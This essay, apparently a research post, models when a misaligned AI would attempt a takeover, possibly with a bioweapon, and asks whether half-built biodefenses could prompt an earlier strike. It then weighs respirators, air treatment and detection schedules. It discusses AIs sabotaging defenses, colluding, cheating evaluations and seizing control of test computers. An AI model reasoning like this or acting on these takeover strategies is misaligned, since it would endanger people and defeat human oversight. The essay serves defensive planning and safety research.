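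That may be right about the danger from human attackers, but it doesn't settle whether an attacker's odds of success are rising or falling. A new ability to build a weapon does not improve those odds if defenses improve faster. One commenter similarly objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the systems for managing it. The commenter pointed to cybersecurity, where defenders with even a short head start can use a powerful new model to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit.

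Another commenter doubted that this would work in biology, and thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before Covid because trust in public health had collapsed and budgets had shrunk. Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but someone has to manufacture, ship and install each air filter.

If attackers are ahead now but defenders could eventually be ahead, the AI's window of opportunity would open and then close, as in the models of invasions and cyberattacks. When it starts to close would depend mainly on when people decide to pay for the defenses.

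### Who would build the defenses?

Buterin thinks AI itself could speed up biodefenses enough for them to be ready in time. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AIs use biological weapons to kill most of humanity in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet *AI 2027* also predicts that medicine will have cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

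Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system might cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this reduction would bring the number to one or below and the outbreak would stop growing. His full range is 10- to 20-fold, and measles could still spread at the low end.

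Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But the defenses could still be useful even if people couldn't win cleanly. He argues that a high probability of failing even partially would strongly discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. This is deterrence by denial, and it is weaker against an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon.

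Buterin says the defenses work only if the leading AI does not control the people or machines that provide physical security everywhere, cannot hack all the defenses at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular plan of attack. But in his scenario all the most capable AIs are misaligned, and people would be relying on them to build the defenses. These AIs could make a show of funding many protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, made much the same objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, questioned whether people build defenses in advance. He asked why, before chatbot-encouraged delusions became a problem,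 nobody had made an AI to talk people out of them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover, thought that this kind of neglect could expose the AI. Developers could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, people would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. Davidson doubted that a company would make that much effort, and was unsure how much it would help.

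Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what an omission means. Many people want OpenAI to adopt rules that prevent it from gaining unaccountable power. OpenAI has not done everything outside experts might recommend, but there is still no consensus that it is acting in bad faith. He conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company already distrusted the AI.

They also disagreed about how large a head start would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind the misaligned ones would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because both a takeover and a large building programme would take years. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warned that having several rival AIs would not help if all were misaligned, since they might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

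A misaligned AI could do more damage by building some defenses than others. A laboratory can check whether a respirator stops 99% of particles without trusting whoever designed it. It is much harder to check that detection software written by an AI will report every new virus, including one the AI would prefer people to miss. If an AI has left a gap in the software, people may believe that its opportunity to attack is shrinking when the AI knows that it is not. The AI would then have no reason to strike early, and the defense would fail when people needed it.

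## Can partial defenses raise total risk, or do they only bring it forward?

The misaligned AI in the earlier example has a 20% chance of taking over now (p₁) and will have a 50% chance later (p₂). It has an 80% chance of still being in place at the later date (s), and peace is worth 0.10 to it (r) on a scale where a successful takeover is worth 1. These numbers and the ones added here for biodefenses are invented.

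If nobody builds biodefenses, the AI waits. It lasts until the later date in 80% of cases and then has an even chance of winning, so a takeover and a failed attack each have a 40% chance. In the remaining 20% of cases, its developers replace it before it attacks.

Now suppose a government announces a large programme of respirators and air filters that will take several years. The AI's chance of success today stays at 20%, but its chance later drops to 15%. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14, less than the 0.20 from striking now, so the AI strikes now. A much faster programme might cut today's chance to 8% and the later one to 5%. Striking now would then be worth 0.08 and waiting 0.06, so the AI would do best to keep the peace.

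| | What the AI does | Takeover | Failed attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biodefenses | Waits | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow, visible build-up | Strikes now | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Fast build-up | Keeps the peace | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The slow build-up brings the attack forward and makes it certain, so near-term risk rises. It also doubles the number of failed attacks. But it halves the chance of a takeover, because the AI gives up a good chance of succeeding later for a poor chance now.

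A more modest programme wouldn't provoke an early takeover attempt, because this AI hurries only if its chance of succeeding later drops below 22.5%. If the programme cut that chance from 50% to 40%, the chance of a takeover would fall from 40% to 32%. A programme that is short of money and behind schedule, as much of biodefense is today, may not come close to pushing the AI's later chance below 22.5%.

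### When takeover becomes more likely

The result changes if the AI has only a 30% chance of lasting until the later date. Without biodefenses it still waits, but only narrowly, since waiting is worth 0.22 and striking now is worth 0.20. The chance of a takeover is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and the chance of no attack is 70%. If the government announces the slow programme, waiting is worth less than 0.12, so the AI strikes now. People are then less safe from this AI than if they had built nothing, because the chance of a takeover rises from 15% to 20% and the chance of a failed attack rises from 15% to 80%.

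When a build-up leaves today's odds alone but turns waiting into striking now, takeover risk rises only if

s·p₂ < p₁ < s·p₂ + (1 − s)·r

Here p₂ is the AI's later chance without the defenses. The left-hand inequality means that an attack now is more likely to succeed than the plan to wait was, and the right-hand one means that the AI preferred to wait anyway. With the other numbers unchanged, both hold only if the AI's chance of lasting is between 25% and 40%. Below 25%, it would attack now whatever people built, while above 40%, attacking now lowers its chance of winning.

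An AI that cares only about winning (r = 0) can never meet this condition. It already acts at the moment that gives it the best chance of winning, after allowing for the risk of replacement. Making one of its options worse can't improve the best one, so if defenses make it act sooner, it does so with worse odds.

An AI that puts some value on peace may choose to wait, even though waiting lowers its chance of winning, because it also gives a fair chance of a peaceful end. Defenses that spoil the later attack make waiting less attractive, so the AI may instead attack immediately, when it is more likely to succeed. In the 30% case, the programme harms both sides, and the AI ends up with 0.20 instead of 0.22.

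The increase can't be larger than (1 − s)·r, which is seven percentage points in the 30% case, but it can be much larger for an AI that expects replacement and hardly minds it. Suppose peace is worth 0.19 to the AI, and the AI has a 5% chance of lasting. Without defenses it waits, and the chance of a takeover is 2.5%. The slow programme makes it strike now, which raises that chance to 20%. If peace were worth 0.21, the same programme would make it give up on attacking. The worst outcomes therefore depend on a narrow range of values, and nobody could know whether a real AI fell inside it.

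### Two ways to avoid the early attack

The fast build-up avoids the early attack only because the defenses are in place before the AI can act on news of them. By the time the AI decides, its chance of success has already fallen far enough to make peace its best option. This is consistent with Powell, who found that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war when the declining side sees the shift coming while it is still strong. If the AI heard about the programme while its chance was still 20%, and expected that chance to drop to 5%, it would strike at once.

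The defenses also have to be good enough to deter an attack. If the fast programme cut an attack's chance of success today only to 15%, the AI would still prefer attacking to peace, and 85% of such attacks would fail. An AI that puts no value on peace would attack even at 8%, because it has nothing to lose. The forum post *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a new model in this position. The model expects its developers to retrain it and competitors to overtake it, and it thinks later AIs are very unlikely to produce anything it values. The post concludes that such a model would do best to attempt a takeover even with very poor odds. Biodefenses could make that attempt less likely to succeed, but they could not deter it.

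People can also avoid the early attack by making peace worth more to the AI. If r is 0.25, the slow programme no longer provokes a strike, since striking now is worth 0.20, waiting 0.17 and peace 0.25. The higher value of peace would not be enough without biodefenses, because the AI would still wait for its 50% chance, which would be worth 0.45.

Peace is the AI's best option whenever r is greater than both p₁ and p₂, however likely the AI is to last. In the example, r has to exceed 0.50 with no biodefenses, 0.20 with the slow build-up and 0.08 with the fast one. So although the slow build-up is dangerous if people offer the AI nothing, it also means they can keep the peace by offering much less than they would need to with no biodefenses.

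The deals that Redwood Research proposes could raise r if the AI believes the offer. The AI doesn't need feelings for this to work. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, told the news site Transformer that what matters is whether AIs respond to incentives (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*).

A high r isn't always good for people. An AI may accept peace because it expects a misaligned successor to pursue some of its goals. Biodefenses would help keep such an AI peaceful, but the danger would then come from the successor.

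### Existing defenses and expected ones

Respirators that people already own make striking now less attractive to the AI because they lower its chance of success today. Respirators on order lower only its future chance, so they make waiting less attractive. The AI therefore has a reason to hurry only if it expects defenses to grow further.

Suppose a country already has defenses that halve the AI's chances, to 10% now and 25% later, and everyone knows it won't build more. Striking now is worth 0.10 and waiting is worth 0.22, so the AI waits. The chance of a takeover is 20%, the same as with the slow build-up. But the chance of a failed attack is 60% instead of 80%, and there is no early attack.

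Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studied a case in which conditions stay the same over time. The AI faces the same risk of shutdown in every period. It can end that risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but requires a fight in which the AI loses a fixed amount of value. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI values each period at 99% of the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of normal operation. Seizing control is worth 99 periods, minus what the AI loses in the fight. The AI therefore seizes control if it would lose less than about 49 periods' worth of operation.

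Under Saklakov's assumptions, the AI attacks immediately or never, since waiting can't improve its position. If biodefenses increased the losses from fighting, they could only push this AI toward peace. They couldn't make it attack sooner, because an AI that was ever going to attack would already have done so. These assumptions leave out failed attacks and the change over time that makes a half-built defense dangerous.

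An AI may find it hard to tell how strong defenses are now from how fast they are growing. If a government delivers 30 million respirators, the AI's odds today get worse, but the delivery may also convince it that more are coming, which would give it a reason to attack sooner. If the fast programme has instead cut the AI's chance of success to 8%, but the AI expects that chance to recover to 50% as the stockpile expires, it will wait, and the programme will have postponed the danger without reducing it.

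### What failed attacks cost

A failed attack could be anything from a plot discovered in time to a pandemic that kills billions without giving the AI control. Whether to accept more failed attacks in return for fewer takeovers depends on which kind of failure is more typical.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. The author calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The author also warns that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, but gives no separate estimate for those deaths.

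If a takeover kills 50% of people on average and a failed attack kills a fraction f, expected deaths in the main example are

- 0.40 × 50% + 0.40 × f without biodefenses
- 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × f with the slow build-up

The slow build-up leaves expected deaths unchanged when a typical failed attack kills 25% of people (f = 25%). If such an attack kills 5%, the slow build-up lowers expected deaths from 22% to 14% of the population. If it kills 40%, the slow build-up raises them from 36% to 42%.

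Hurrying may also make an attack deadlier. Redwood Research expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for them to take over any other way. If an early takeover killed 70% of people instead of 50%, the break-even point for failed attacks would drop from 25% to 15%.

A takeover would end human control for good, in addition to causing deaths. If the harm from a takeover is 1 and the harm from a failed attack is c, the slow build-up in the main example is worse only if c is more than 0.5. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term future would probably set c far below that, since people can recover from a disaster that leaves them in charge. In the 30% case, the slow build-up is worse whatever the value of c, because it makes both takeovers and failed attacks more likely.

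A failed attack may also be followed by another. If a real build-up continues after the first attack, some of the equipment will arrive in time for the next one, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

All these figures are also conditional on a misaligned AI existing and being able to attack. If the chance of that is only 5%, the extra 40 percentage points of failed attacks shrink to two. Biodefense also has benefits that don't depend on that chance. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Center for Global Development estimates roughly even odds of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid within 25 years. Respirators bought because of AI would protect people in such a pandemic too.

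### An AI that misjudges its chances

The analysis so far has assumed that the AI knows its own odds of success. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, likewise assumes that an AI's view of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated", though he says one could relax this assumption.

The reassuring result for an AI that cares only about winning no longer holds if the AI misjudges its chances. Suppose such an AI has a 20% chance of winning if it strikes now and a 30% chance of lasting long enough to strike later. It believes a later strike would have an 80% chance of success, when the real figure is 50%. It waits, because 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 is more than 0.20, though its real chance of winning by waiting is only 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. If a visible biodefense programme corrects this overestimate, the AI will strike now, and its real chance of winning will rise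 from 15% to 20%.

Even after a fast build-up, an AI may attack because it is overconfident about its present chances. Peace is worth 0.10 to the AI in that case and striking now is worth 0.08, so it attacks if it overestimates its chance of success by just three percentage points. Saklakov uses a margin of 5% to decide whether an AI has a significant incentive to fight, partly because such estimates will be wrong. He calls the figure somewhat arbitrary, but a defense that barely makes peace the better choice clearly isn't enough.

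*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, an essay arguing that faulty AIs will attack too early, adds that there will be many models of uneven quality. Even if the best one stops making things up, lower-quality imitations may not. If 20 misaligned AIs each have a 5% chance of attacking by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Respirators that people already have still protect them against an AI that attacks without thinking about the future, but promises of future respirators do nothing against it.

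An AI can also be wrong about whether a build-up is happening. In 2003, as Kocher recounts, the United States attacked Iraq over a nuclear programme that did not exist. A biodefense programme that was announced but never built could provoke an attack in the same way. In the main example, a false announcement would lead the AI to strike now at 20%, just as the slow build-up does, but no equipment would ever arrive to protect the survivors.

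### If the AI doesn't need a pathogen

Biodefenses can prompt an AI to attack early only if its later chance of success depends heavily on biological weapons. Suppose robots or cyberattacks would give it a 40% chance later without any pathogen. Its later chance can't fall below 40% however good the biodefenses are, so it keeps waiting. The chance of a takeover falls from 40% to 32%, without provoking an early attack. In the main example, biodefenses cause an early strike only if the AI's best alternative to biological weapons has less than a 22.5% chance of success.

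Many AIs may have better alternatives that don't depend on a pathogen. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can do all of a company's AI research, partly because people lose oversight. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a summary of lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, reports his view that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, though it lacked some important steps.

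Other routes to takeover also limit how much biodefenses can deter. If a cyberattack gives the AI a 15% chance of takeover whether it strikes now or later, then even with the fast build-up, striking now is worth 0.15, waiting 0.14 and peace 0.10. The AI therefore attacks now, though its chance of takeover is much lower than the original 40%. It might also have less reason to kill people in the process.

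### Lost time and the next AI

An AI that waits gives people time to find out that it is misaligned. The calculation includes some of this benefit, because s covers the risk that developers replace the AI before it acts. But the AI could underestimate that risk. Suppose it thinks it has an 80% chance of lasting, but researchers are so close to catching it that the real chance is 30%. Without biodefenses, it would wait, and the real chance of a takeover would be 15%. The slow build-up would lead it to act before the researchers finished, raising the chance of a takeover to 20%.

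In the main example, this requires people to have more than a 60% chance of stopping the AI during the time they lose, which is a lot to expect. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks none of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie to get high scores is reliable yet. He also expects AI capabilities to grow much faster in 2027 and 2028. More time could still be valuable if people used it to make deals with weak AIs. But according to the post about the weak AI, slowing the development of new models would also give a misaligned model longer to plan before a competitor appeared.

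Replacing the AI doesn't necessarily make people safe, because the next model may also be misaligned. This could reverse the result in the 30% case. Suppose that, without biodefenses, a successor would have a 15% chance of taking over whenever developers replaced the first AI peacefully. The total chance of a takeover is 15% plus 0.7 × 15%, or 25.5%. With the slow build-up, the first AI strikes now and wins in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, the successor faces finished biodefenses and people who have survived an attack. If that cuts the successor's chance of taking over to 3%, the total is 20% plus 0.8 × 3%, or 22.4%.

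The slow build-up is better here as long as the successor's chance after a failed attack is below about 7%. That chance depends largely on whether people learn from the attack. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on extinction risk from AI, argues that they may not. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, AI companies might say that the problem was human misuse and that they had to hurry to build an AI for pandemic defense. People could misread a pathogen released by an AI just as easily, especially if nobody could tell where it came from.

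*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that because the evidence may be ambiguous, people should prepare in advance to use it. Models that expect their developers to change them might make clumsy or partial attempts, which would be easier to study than a pandemic. If people misread the attack and the successor keeps a 10% chance, the total risk with the slow build-up is 28%, and they would have done better to leave the first AI waiting.

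## In what order and how fast should biodefenses be built?

A government that wants to deter a misaligned AI without provoking an early strike should begin with the defenses it can use soonest, because defenses deter an attacker once they work but can prompt it to strike sooner while they are only promised. Some of the quickest measures are also among the cheapest, but someone has to work out the details of most of them before an emergency.

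### Respirators

Reusable respirators still cost more than the $10 each that Snyder-Beattie is aiming for. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours paid about $50 for each of his. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) assumes the same price and urges the US government to buy a first 200,000 for about $10 million. Snyder-Beattie expects to lower the cost by using food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone, fitting one filter instead of two, and producing far more respirators.

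Even at today's prices, reusable respirators are cheaper to use than disposable N95 masks. Walker and colleagues report that equipping one person for a year of a pandemic would cost $30 to $180 with reusable respirators and $62.50 to $392.50 with N95s. A reserve of reusable respirators could also be distributed immediately, whereas increasing the supply of disposable masks in an emergency can take months, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

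Estimates of how many respirators the United States needs vary by a factor of about two. Snyder-Beattie's proposed reserve would hold 30 million. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are at most about 45 million "vital" workers, who keep society's basic functions going and probably can't work from home. The research firm Gryphon Scientific recommended 58 million respirators, enough to protect essential workers for 150 days with some allowance for loss and damage. Buying one for each of 45 million workers would cost $450 million at $10 each or $2.25 billion at $50 each.

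These totals leave out people whom an ordinary half-mask doesn't fit. Snyder-Beattie says his model fits 90% of faces at the first try, but he warned Wiblin that a beard would be a problem. Gryphon Scientific recommended that a tenth of government stockpiles consist of powered respirators, which use a fan to supply filtered air and can accommodate beards and headwear. Mulhall and colleagues estimated that these cost $1,000 to $2,000 each. Providing them to the 10% of vital workers whom the half-mask doesn't fit, about 4.5 million people, would cost $4.5 billion to $9 billion, at least twice as much as protecting the other 40.5 million with $50 respirators. A government short of time would do better to equip the 90% first and ask some of the others to shave so that the half-mask fits them.

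### The comparison with missile defense

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defense and that a respirator for every American would be "two orders of magnitude cheaper", or about 1% of that. The comparison is roughly right if the cost is spread over the 20 years he expects a respirator to last in storage.

With a population of 333 million, the calculation is

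- 333 million × $10 = $3.33 billion
- $3.33 billion ÷ 20 years = $167 million a year
- $167 million ÷ $10 billion = 1.7%

At $5 per respirator, which Snyder-Beattie calls ideal, the share would be 0.8%. At the $50 that Wiblin paid, it would be 8.3%. Snyder-Beattie says current tests support a 20-year lifespan, but he would like more of them. If the respirators lasted only ten years, both shares would double. His $10 billion figure for missile defense is a round number, and a larger budget would make the shares smaller. None of these figures includes the cost of storage, delivery or powered respirators.

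The yearly figure is fair for comparing costs, but it is a poor guide to how fast to spend. A government that bought $167 million worth of respirators each year would take 20 years to cover everyone, and the first ones would be wearing out as the last arrived. Covering everyone within a year would require spending the whole $3.33 billion at once, about a third of a year's missile-defense spending on Snyder-Beattie's figure.

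### Air, detection and vaccines

Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that glycol vapor cut airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects a 30-fold cut in ordinary rooms. He considers the vapor very safe to breathe but wants more research on long-term exposure. Households could also disinfect surfaces with hypochlorous acid, which they can make by running an electric current through salt water.

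Many households might also be able to improvise air filters. Snyder-Beattie says that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, the fine type used in hospital clean rooms, and that people might be able to make such filters from household insulation. He said in 2025 that this works "on paper", but that nobody was working on it full-time. He wants a team to spend two years testing every method and then publish a guidebook.

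Far-UVC lamps would be more convenient than masks, since people can install them and largely forget about them. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a draft essay by someone who has worked on far-UVC, argues that this is a great advantage, because people forget to wear masks or wear them badly. Lamps in enough buildings might stop an outbreak before anyone noticed it. But Snyder-Beattie doesn't think they could be everywhere within two years, and he wants more studies first.

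Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025, one wastewater-sequencing project he funds would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1% of a population. Wiblin pointed out that catching an outbreak when it is ten times smaller requires scanning about ten times as much material, at about ten times the cost, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was a big problem.

Suppose infections double every three days and, for simplicity, never slow down. An outbreak that has reached 1% of people will reach half of them in about 17 days. Detecting it at 0.1% gives about 27 days of warning, so the tenfold increase in cost adds ten days. Either warning might be long enough to deliver respirators from a warehouse, but even 27 days is too short to make a vaccine.

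Even a vaccine developed within the target of 100 days would often come too late. Snyder-Beattie says the omicron variant of Covid infected roughly 80% of China's population in six weeks. Once a vaccine was developed, factories would still have to produce enough doses, and he recalls that some Covid vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries. For some threats, a vaccine may not be possible. Scientists have been trying to make one for HIV for 40 years.

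### What helps soonest

The table lists these measures roughly in the order they could lower an attacker's chance of success. Several of the times are judgments and could be wrong by a year or more.

| Measure | Cost | When it could help | Whom it could protect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators that employers already own | Mostly planning | Within months | About one vital worker in nine | Finding and moving them |
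| Glycol and improvised filters | Low, as the materials exist | Within two years | Most households, if the methods work | Testing and clear instructions |
| New respirators for vital workers | $450 million to $2.25 billion, plus powered models | From the first delivery until about two and a half years | Up to 45 million people | Orders, factories and approval |
| Sequencing | Ten times more to catch an outbreak ten times smaller | Now, on a small scale | No one directly | Money and staff |
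| Far-UVC lamps | High | After more than two years | People in fitted buildings | Lamp supply and safety studies |
| Vaccines within 100 days | Hundreds of millions of dollars each | Months after an attack | Potentially everyone | Research, trials and production |

The first row comes from Mulhall and colleagues, who estimate that private employers have about 4.8 million reusable respirators, far more than the roughly 279,000 they assume remain in the national stockpile. Among other measures, they recommend that a country caught unprepared collect the employers' respirators and give them to vital workers. A government could prepare for this now by listing who owns the respirators, agreeing to pay the owners for them and planning how to move them.

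Plans and tested instructions have the unusual strategic advantage of giving an attacker hardly any reason to hurry. Once they exist, people can use them to turn materials already in the country into defenses, without a long buildup that the attacker can watch. The attacker's chance of success falls immediately, and the attacker can expect little further decline.

Sequencing ranks below respirators because a warning is of little use to people without respirators. Sequencing becomes more valuable as people get them, especially against a disease that spreads without obvious symptoms, since people wear respirators only when they know they need them. A small sequencing programme is therefore worth running from the start, and a large one makes more sense once there are respirators to hand out.

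Lamps and vaccines come last in the table, but research on them shouldn't wait, because it takes so long. Starting early may not be very provocative either. An AI that expects its developers to replace it in 18 months has little reason to care about lamps due in ten years, unless it expects a successor to share its goals. It would care much more about a respirator stockpile due next year. Delays are therefore most dangerous in programmes due to finish within a few years.

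### Is there a threshold?

A respirator can save the person wearing it, but keeping a country running takes many of them. Power, water and food depend on one another, and Mulhall and colleagues warn that a failure in one could spread to the others. Until enough workers in all three sectors have protection, an attacker may still be able to cause a collapse.

Suppose power, water and food services employ 45 million people, each service needs 80% of its usual staff to run, and nobody will work without a respirator. If a government has 20 million respirators and spreads them evenly, only 44% of each workforce can come in, and all three services fail everywhere. If it concentrates them in regions that employ 25 million of these workers, all three services keep running for more than half the country.

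Few governments could openly choose which regions to save, and electricity grids cross regional borders. But the example shows that the order of delivery can matter as much as the number delivered. It also shows why even distribution might increase the danger of an early strike. The attacker's chance of success would hardly change for most of the programme, then fall sharply as the country crossed the threshold. Delivering to one self-sufficient region at a time would make the decline more gradual.

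A government can also lower the threshold. Mulhall and colleagues suggest safe housing at workplaces, different shift patterns and cleaner air in places where disease spreads easily, such as food-processing plants. If these measures cut the number of vital workers who needed respirators by a third, 30 million respirators would be enough.

An AI takeover attempt could raise the threshold again. Snyder-Beattie noted that if society were also fighting an AI, many more people might have to go to work, such as cybersecurity staff and the people sent to shut down data centers. A list of essential workers drawn up for Covid could easily omit them.

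Protecting vital workers would not stop the disease from spreading among everyone else. Suppose people wearing respirators almost never catch or pass on an infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, more than two-thirds of the population would have to wear respirators before the outbreak began to shrink. For a disease as contagious as measles, with about 15 new infections per case, more than 93% would have to wear them. The 45 million vital workers are only about 14% of Americans, so most other people would have to stay at home.

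Workers also have to trust their protective equipment. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute this largely to fear of infection. Ebola was far less widespread than Covid later became. A government that only counts its stockpiled respirators may overestimate how many people would come to work.

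### Three schedules

A government with a fixed budget could protect the most important people first, improve every kind of defense together, or build a stockpile and distribute it all at the end. To compare these schedules, suppose that the whole budget would buy two million respirators a month if spent on nothing else, and that 45 million vital workers need one each.

| Schedule | Workers equipped after one year | All 45 million equipped after |
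|---|---|---|
| Quick partial cover | 24 million | 23 months |
| Steady growth on four fronts | 6 million | 7.5 years |
| Stockpile, then distribute | None, with 24 million in storage | About 2 years |

Quick partial cover gives power, water and food the shortest period of transitional vulnerability. Each delivery also lowers the attacker's current chance of success, if the delivery goes where it can keep a whole set of services running. But cleaner buildings, better detection and new vaccines all start almost two years later, so the wider population remains exposed for longer.

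Under steady growth, respirators get only a quarter of the budget, and the vital workforce stays below full strength for more than seven years. Detection and vaccine research start sooner, which could matter more against a pathogen that masks don't stop. But this schedule has the worst timing for deterrence, because an attacker can see that large improvements are coming and has years to act before most of them arrive.

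Stockpiling takes about as long as quick partial cover, but its effect in the meantime depends on how fast the respirators can be delivered. If trucks can reach every power station within a few days of a warning, the 24 million respirators in storage after a year are almost as good as respirators in workers' lockers. If delivery would take two months, they are nearly useless against a fast outbreak, and the attacker's chance of success stays high until the government hands them out, then drops suddenly. The attacker therefore has a deadline. In the bargaining models, this kind of sudden shift is the most likely to cause an early strike. Central warehouses are also easier to sabotage than millions of homes.

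The best schedule would probably provide partial protection quickly while reserving some money for inexpensive preparation of the other defenses. The government could send the first respirators to hospitals, power stations and waterworks while small teams tested improvised air treatment and ran a modest sequencing network. Later respirators could go into regional warehouses, provided that officials rehearsed delivery before the warehouses were full. Once vital workers were protected, most of the money could go to protecting buildings and buying respirators for everyone else.

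Hospitals would also find it easier to expand the use of reusable respirators in an emergency if staff already wore them routinely, according to the trade publication *Infection Control Today*. Walker and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which about half of healthcare workers preferred reusable or powered respirators to N95s. The most common complaint about reusable respirators was that they made communication harder.

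### The case against waiting

If half-built defenses are dangerous, a government could wait and deploy everything at once, but this would leave people exposed to natural pandemics and human attackers in the meantime. A mass rollout is also hard to hide, so an AI might learn of the plan anyway.

Suppose a government delays buying respirators for three years so that all its defenses are ready together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* extrapolates from history to put the chance of a future pandemic at 4% to 11% or more over 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, the 4% figure implies about a 0.6% chance of a pandemic during the delay. The Center for Global Development estimates roughly even odds of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid within 25 years, which implies about an 8% chance during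 the delay.

Those figures describe a danger that exists whatever AI does. Waiting reduces the danger from AI only if a misaligned AI can already attack and gradual hardening would make it attack sooner, which requires a fairly narrow range of circumstances. An AI's attack could be much deadlier than another Covid, so the two probabilities can't be compared directly. But waiting may not prevent the attack, since the government's eventual announcement of its programme could give the AI the same reason to attack before the biodefenses were built.

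The National Academies' *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022) cites estimates that a shortage of protective equipment in 2020 may have caused 1,000 to 2,000 Covid deaths among American health staff and other essential workers, at a cost of $5 billion to $10 billion. Giving 45 million workers a respirator each would cost less, at $2.25 billion at today's price.

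Partial defenses may also discourage human attackers, who are often less capable than the AI considered here. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues that they might not bother if they expected filters and lamps to stop the disease. A commenter on it pointed out that these attackers could switch to another weapon, but thought this would usually reduce the overall danger because chemical weapons, for example, don't spread from person to person as some diseases do. This reassurance doesn't apply to an AI that could switch to cyberattacks or robots.

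### Factories and regulators

A manufacturer might object that strategy has little to do with the pace, because nobody can distribute respirators that don't exist. At a National Academies workshop, Nicole McCullough of the manufacturer 3M recalled an unprecedented jump in demand for protective equipment in early 2020, partly because many companies and hospitals had not stockpiled their own. Approval also takes time. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tests and approves respirators for American workplaces, as Moore, Greenawald and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*. Walker and colleagues want NIOSH to create a faster approval process with the Food and Drug Administration.

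These limits partly reflect earlier choices about money and rules. At the meeting Walker and colleagues describe, participants said that people had been discussing the need for more reusable respirators for over two decades. Even when production is slow, a government can decide who gets the first million respirators.

The hardest conflict is between building stockpiles quickly and keeping factories in business. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading purchases over a product's shelf life to give manufacturers steady orders. For 45 million respirators that last 20 years, this means buying 2.25 million a year. A factory able to make two million a month could produce all 45 million in under two years, but would then need only about 9% of its capacity for replacements. Few companies would therefore build one without a guarantee.

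A government could pay the company to keep the spare capacity ready, or help it sell abroad. Wiblin guessed there might be a billion essential workers worldwide. Replacing their respirators every 20 years would take 50 million a year, enough demand for two such factories. Foreign sales would also protect more people and might make other governments less suspicious of a large stockpile. But these sales would be harder to win if the respirators were expensive, and the National Academies expect protective equipment made in the United States to cost 20% to 50% more than equipment made abroad.

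Another article from the Federation of American Scientists argues against large, static stockpiles, citing the 2009 flu pandemic and Covid. It recommends rotating N95s through the stockpile and keeping production steady so that it can expand in a crisis. This is good advice for disposable masks, which expire sooner and which each person needs in large numbers. It applies less to a respirator that can last 20 years in storage, although officials would still have to inspect the stock.

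### Speed and quality

Rushing could also produce defenses that work poorly. Suppose a hurried mask design lets through 10% of particles instead of 1%. When two people wearing these masks meet, one particle in a hundred passes between them instead of one in ten thousand. The weaker mask would still help someone who had no other protection. But if people believed it was as good as the 1% mask, they might take risks that it could not protect them from.

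Some basic tests still have not been done. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that people needed to find out how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours, and that he had never worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try it. A test like this costs little compared with an order for 45 million respirators, and a government could run it while the first 200,000 were in use.

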